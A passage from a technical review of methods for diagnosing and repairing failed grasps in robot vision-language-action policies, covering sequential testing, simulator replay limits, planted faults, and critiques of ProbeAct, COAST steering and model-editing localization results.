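independent ones. With ten starting positions, 20 noise samples each and a correlation of 0.3, the 200 rollouts are worth about 30. Twenty more starting positions would therefore be more useful than 20 more noise samples for each old one, unless the question concerns one particular attempt.

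### Stopping early and testing many components

It is tempting to check the result after every trial and stop as soon as it looks significant. With an ordinary test, this makes false positives much more common. Snyder and colleagues developed a test that allows for it. Each trial gives the two policies scores $r_0$ and $r_1$ between 0 and 1, and the evidence that the second is better starts at $X_0 = 1$ and changes by a factor:

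$$X_n = X_{n-1}\big(1 + \xi_{n-1}\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\big).$$

The weight $\xi_{n-1}$, between 0 and 1, may depend only on earlier trials. If the repaired policy is no better, $X$ does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the investigator checks. With the weight fixed at 0.5, $X$ reaches $1.5^8$, or about 26, after eight trials in a row in which only the repaired policy succeeds, so the test can stop.

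Snyder and colleagues report that their test needs up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that STEP, an earlier sequential test that records only success or failure, needs up to 32% fewer trials than its predecessors. Part of the newer test's advantage comes from scoring partial progress. A policy that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero, but their progress scores differ greatly. Abuelsamen cites a difference that took 80 trials to establish from successes and 18 from continuous scores. For the missed grasp, the score could be based on the distance between the hand and the bowl when the fingers close. However, a better score shows only that the hand got closer, so the investigator still has to count how often the grasp missed.

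An investigator who tests 1,000 features at the 5% level can expect about 50 false alarms even if none of the features matters. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 80% then takes about 600 rollouts per condition instead of 200, or some 600,000 in total. It is more practical to screen all the features quickly, keep the ten most suspicious, and test those on new starting positions. Correcting for ten tests requires only about 330 rollouts per condition. The new starting positions are essential because features that reached the shortlist partly by luck will look too important in the data used to choose them.

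### What limits a replay

Paired runs and Ko's fault-isolation query both work best in a deterministic simulator, but rounding can differ between runs even with a fixed random seed. In a loop where offsets grow by 20% at every step, a rounding difference of a ten-millionth of a metre grows to a centimetre after about 63 steps.

Contact can magnify a difference much faster, as when a finger only just catches or misses the rim of the bowl. Abuelsamen explains that a finger can push but not pull, so the equations of motion change form whenever a contact begins or ends. Even in idealised physics, a rod sliding on rough ground has no consistent solution in some positions and more than one in others. Simulators therefore solve contacts approximately.

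An investigator should first replay the failed rollout many times without changing anything. If it fails the same way every time, a single altered replay is informative, but if it fails in, say, 14 of 20 replays, the investigator has to compare failure rates with and without the change. The investigator should then replay the rollout with a meaningless change of the same size, such as shifting the network's activations in a random direction. If that prevents the failure as often as changing the suspected feature does, the rollout was probably so close to success that almost any disturbance could have changed the outcome.

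A simulated repair may also depend on unrealistic physics. Simulators that approximate contact let bodies overlap. Abuelsamen describes a study of simulated hands in which the fingers could sink so deep into an object that it couldn't fall out, which raised the success rate. An intervention that presses the fingers further into the bowl might appear to fix a weak grasp in simulation but do nothing on a real robot.

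Simulated success can also be far from real success. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts at a task and 47 of 50 real ones. One way to correct for this is to run some starting positions both in simulation and on the robot. If $Y$ is the real outcome and $S$ the simulated one, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \text{average of } S \text{ over many simulations} \;+\; \text{average of } (Y - S) \text{ over the pairs}.$$

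The corrected estimate is more precise than one from the real trials alone only if $Y - S$ varies less than $Y$. If $Y$ and $S$ are equally variable, their correlation must exceed 0.5. Abuelsamen reports that the method, from Badithela and colleagues, saves up to a quarter of the real trials when the correlation is high and none when it is near zero. Investigators could apply the same correction to the effect of an intervention, with $Y$ as the change in outcome on the robot and $S$ as the change in the simulator.

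A learned world model, a network trained to predict what the cameras will record after each action, could replace the hand-built simulator. Snyder and colleagues consider such models promising for evaluating policies but, like simulators, imperfect substitutes for real trials. Replaying a failure is harder for a model than estimating an average success rate. A world model trained mostly on successful grasps might predict a bowl in the gripper after a near miss, because that usually came next in its training data. An investigator could check for this by giving the model the recorded actions of known failures and seeing whether it predicts each failure at the right moment. Even a model that passes may be unreliable once an intervention makes the robot do something unlike its training data.

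An investigator cannot replay a physical robot's failure exactly, but can still estimate how often an intervention prevents that kind of failure when the robot starts from similar positions.

### Planting a fault

None of these statistics can confirm that a method has identified the right component, because nobody knows the true cause of a natural failure. MIND's reports, for example, identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases, but the simulator had no record of the cause against which to check them. Ko proposes planting faults with known causes and known backups, and lists this as an open research task.

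An engineer can plant a fault by editing the network. For the missed grasp, the engineer could add a fixed vector to one layer's activations whenever the hand comes within ten centimetres of the bowl, choosing the vector so that the gripper closes early. Ko suggests another method, interchange intervention training. During training, the engineer replaces a chosen component's activation with one from another run and rewards the policy for acting as a simple causal model predicts. If the replacement activation stands for "the hand has arrived", the gripper should close even though the hand is still far away. After enough training, the component controls the closing command, and the engineer can then plant the fault by making it switch on too soon.

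A fair test could go as follows:

1. Plant several kinds of fault that look alike from outside, such as a shifted position estimate, an early closing signal and a movement tied to the bowl's old place.
2. Confirm that removing each fault prevents the failure, and give some of the faults a backup.
3. Add cases in which the network is sound and someone has knocked the camera, so that the right answer is "no internal fault".
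4. Give the policies to an investigator who doesn't know which is which, and count the correct and false accusations.

The last count also needs an interval. A method that finds eight of ten planted faults could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. The method should also beat chance, since picking ten of 100 components at random would include the faulty one 10% of the time.

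Some earlier tests on robots and control policies come close to this. Hossen and colleagues scored CARE using known faults in the robot's settings. De Haan and colleagues knew which misleading input they had added to their policies, but not which part of the network had learned to rely on it.

Ko warns that planted faults have to be as realistic as natural ones. A single added vector is probably easier to find than a fault that ordinary training has spread over many layers. A method that finds the vector may therefore still miss natural faults, though it is unlikely to find them if it misses the vector.

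### Rescuing a grasp from outside the network

If a diagnosis is right, correcting the named fault should stop the failure. This seems to be a more direct test, but a policy can also improve when the correction has little to do with the fault.

*ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to help OpenVLA-OFT recover from failed grasps. The probe estimates object positions from the activations at layer 8, and was trained on 50,000 examples with true positions from the simulator. Under fixed rules, a grasp counts as failed if the gripper has closed completely, or if the hand has risen and the object has not.

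After the first failure, the system pushes the hand back and lets the policy try again. After a second failure in the same region, it puts a spherical barrier of radius $r$ around the point $c$ where the grasp failed. For a hand at $x$, let $h = \lVert x - c \rVert^2 - r^2$, which is positive outside the barrier. The system then changes the policy's movement $u$ by the smallest amount that satisfies

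$$\nabla h^{\top} u \;\ge\; -\gamma h.$$

For example, with $\gamma = 1$, a radius of 3 cm and a hand 4 cm from the centre, $h$ is 7 and the hand may move at most 7/8 cm closer in that step. A movement that already satisfies the condition is not changed.

On LIBERO-plus, a version of LIBERO with seven kinds of disturbance, ProbeAct raised success from 69.6% to 74.1%. The gain was 8.4 points when the robot started in an unusual pose and 7.4 when the camera had moved, but only 0.2 with a new background.

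For the disturbed LIBERO-Goal tasks, the researchers also report outcomes task by task. The policy succeeded both with and without ProbeAct at 1,643 tasks, failed both ways at 724, and succeeded only with ProbeAct at 151. That leaves 73 of the 2,591 tasks unaccounted for. These could be tasks at which only the original policy succeeded, since there is no row for that outcome. However, the published averages of 275 and 255 steps can be reproduced only by counting the 73 as zero steps, which suggests missing data instead. Even if ProbeAct had caused all 73 to fail, the difference between 151 gains and 73 losses would be far too large to be chance.

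The improvement is therefore probably real, but Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the policy still encodes the object's position and that the step from internal features to motor commands fails. They base this on 300 episodes with moved objects, in which they compared the probe's error with the hand's distance from the target when the gripper first closed. In successful episodes, the probe was off by 3.4 cm and the hand by 7.8 cm. In failed ones, the probe was off by 10.4 cm according to the paper's table, or 12.4 cm according to its text, and the hand by 34.9 cm.

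The large gap partly supports this, since a 10 cm misjudgement can't by itself explain a hand that closes 35 cm away. But 10 cm is enough to miss most objects, and the probe's error was three times as large in failures as in successes, so the position estimate may have been at fault too. The probe is also a four-layer network that works on features of the camera image, so it may calculate a position that the policy never calculates or never uses.

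The rescues can't show whether the diagnosis is right, because the barrier changes the movement after the network has produced it. Keeping the hand away from a spot where it has already failed could help whether the policy misjudged the position, closed too early or repeated a memorised path. The barrier formula also doesn't use the probe's estimate of where the object is. A better test would compare moving the hand to the probe's estimate with moving it to a random point nearby. If the probe's estimate worked much better, the activations would at least contain position information accurate enough for a grasp.

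### Gating activations towards successful rollouts

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, intervene inside the network instead. They collect 15 rollouts of a task and separate the activations in successes from those in failures. For each group, they compute a conceptor, a matrix that keeps the directions in which the activations vary a lot and shrinks the others:

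$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1},$$

where $R$ is the covariance of the activations and $\alpha$ sets how much variation a direction needs to survive. A direction with variance $\lambda$ keeps a share $\lambda / (\lambda + \alpha^{-2})$ of its strength. With $\alpha = 1$, a variance of 4 gives 0.8 and a variance of 0.1 gives 0.09.

The two conceptors combine into one that keeps what varies in successes but not in failures:

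$$C_{\mathrm{steer}} = \big(C_{\mathrm{success}}^{-1} + (I - C_{\mathrm{failure}})^{-1} - I\big)^{-1}.$$

A direction that scores 0.8 in successes and 0.1 in failures gets 0.73. One that scores 0.8 in both gets 0.19. While the policy runs, each activation $h$ at the chosen layer becomes

$$h' = \big((1-\beta)\,I + \beta\, C_{\mathrm{steer}}\big)\,h.$$

In most cases, the best strength $\beta$ was 0.1 or 0.3. At 0.1, the two example directions keep 97% and 92% of their magnitude, so the gate changes the balance between them only slightly. Miao and colleagues found that $C_{\mathrm{steer}}$ effectively keeps about 1% of the dimensions, so at this strength the gate also shrinks nearly all the other dimensions by about 10%.

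With the gate, π0.5's success rate rose from 43% to 80% on LIBERO-Long and from 57% to 82% on 26 MetaWorld tasks. GR00T N1.5's rose from 59% to 75% in simulated kitchens. On a real robot, π0.5 improved by an average of 40 points over three tasks with 15 trials each. For MetaWorld and LIBERO, the researchers used policies from early in training because fully trained ones rarely failed. The gate may partly have made up for missing training in those tests, so they are weaker evidence about the occasional failures of a fully trained policy.

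The size of the simulated gains is uncertain. Miao and colleagues state that they chose the settings on 15 rollouts and measured each success rate on 30 new ones. But all 30 rates for the steered π0.5 on LIBERO-Long are multiples of 1/15. With 30 rollouts, about half of the rates would come from an odd number of successes and so would not be multiples of 1/15. These rates probably come from 15 rollouts each. The caption for the MetaWorld results also describes each rate as the best from a search over nine settings. If a policy succeeds 60% of the time and the gate has no effect, the best of nine independent batches of 15 rollouts will still average about 78%.

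As a control, the researchers tested a gate that shrinks as strongly as the real one but keeps random directions, and they again reported the best result of a search. On the 26 MetaWorld tasks, this gate lowered average success by 3 points, while the real one raised it by 22. If both searches were equally large, luck in choosing the settings can't explain the difference, so the directions must matter.

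But the random gate sometimes did almost as well as the real gate on a single task. It raised success at hammering from 33% to 80% and at pushing with a stick from 20% to 73%, compared with 87% and 80% for the real gate. An investigator who had tested just one random gate, on only those two tasks, might have concluded that it had corrected the fault.

Miao and colleagues suspect that the action expert is the bottleneck, because it fails to use what the vision-language model has computed. Their VLA results fit this, but they steered only the action expert, so the results can't show that steering the vision-language model would have worked less well. Buurmeijer and colleagues got π0.5 to grasp a mug by its handle by modifying activations in the vision-language model.

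The researchers also report that a gate from one task often helped on another as much as that task's own gate. If so, the gate suppresses something that many failures share and does not isolate the fault behind any one of them. The published gains need checking, though. The table lists a transfer gain of 67 points for one LIBERO task, but the unmodified policy already succeeded 80% of the time, so the gain could be at most 20 points.

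### Why a repair can work in the wrong place

The same question came up earlier for language models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layer to edit. Causal tracing damages the input and finds the layer where restoring the original activations best recovers a fact. Editing changes a layer's weights so that the model gives a different answer. The tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit, and edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little.

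In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at each location and gave an example in which edits at random locations worked as well as retraining the whole model. By contrast, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) found that edits were more robust to rephrased questions when they targeted the components that look up a fact. The location of a repair may therefore affect how well it generalises more than whether it works in the original test.

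Testing a repair under conditions that change the size of the suspected error can show whether it corrects the source of the error or only compensates for it. Suppose a robot's camera is tilted by three degrees. At a distance of 60 cm, the policy misjudges a bowl's position by about 3.1 cm, and subtracting 3.1 cm from the commanded position makes the grasp succeed, although the commands were not at fault. At 30 cm, the camera's error is only 1.6 cm, so the same correction makes the hand miss by 1.5 cm in the other direction. Straightening the camera works at both distances.

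*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) tested activation steering on a real robot in more than 40 trials. The unmodified policy ran first, and the researchers switched on steering when an operator judged that the policy had failed. The robot then recovered in 59.3% of cases. It might have recovered from some of these failures without steering. It probably would not have escaped a loop, but it might have corrected a wrong turn. Leaving a random half of the failures unsteered for comparison would show how much the steering added.

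Jin and colleagues acknowledge that editing single features can't cleanly isolate causes, even when the edits change how the robot moves. For the missed grasp, a repair is more informative if the investigator also tries to cause the failure in successful rollouts. If raising the closing feature early, within its normal range, makes them fail in the same way, and equally large changes elsewhere in the network do not, the early closing signal is a much better explanation. The investigator should also write down in advance which starting positions the repair ought to fix. If the feature is the cause, suppressing it should fix the rollouts in which it came on early but not those in which the gripper missed for another reason.
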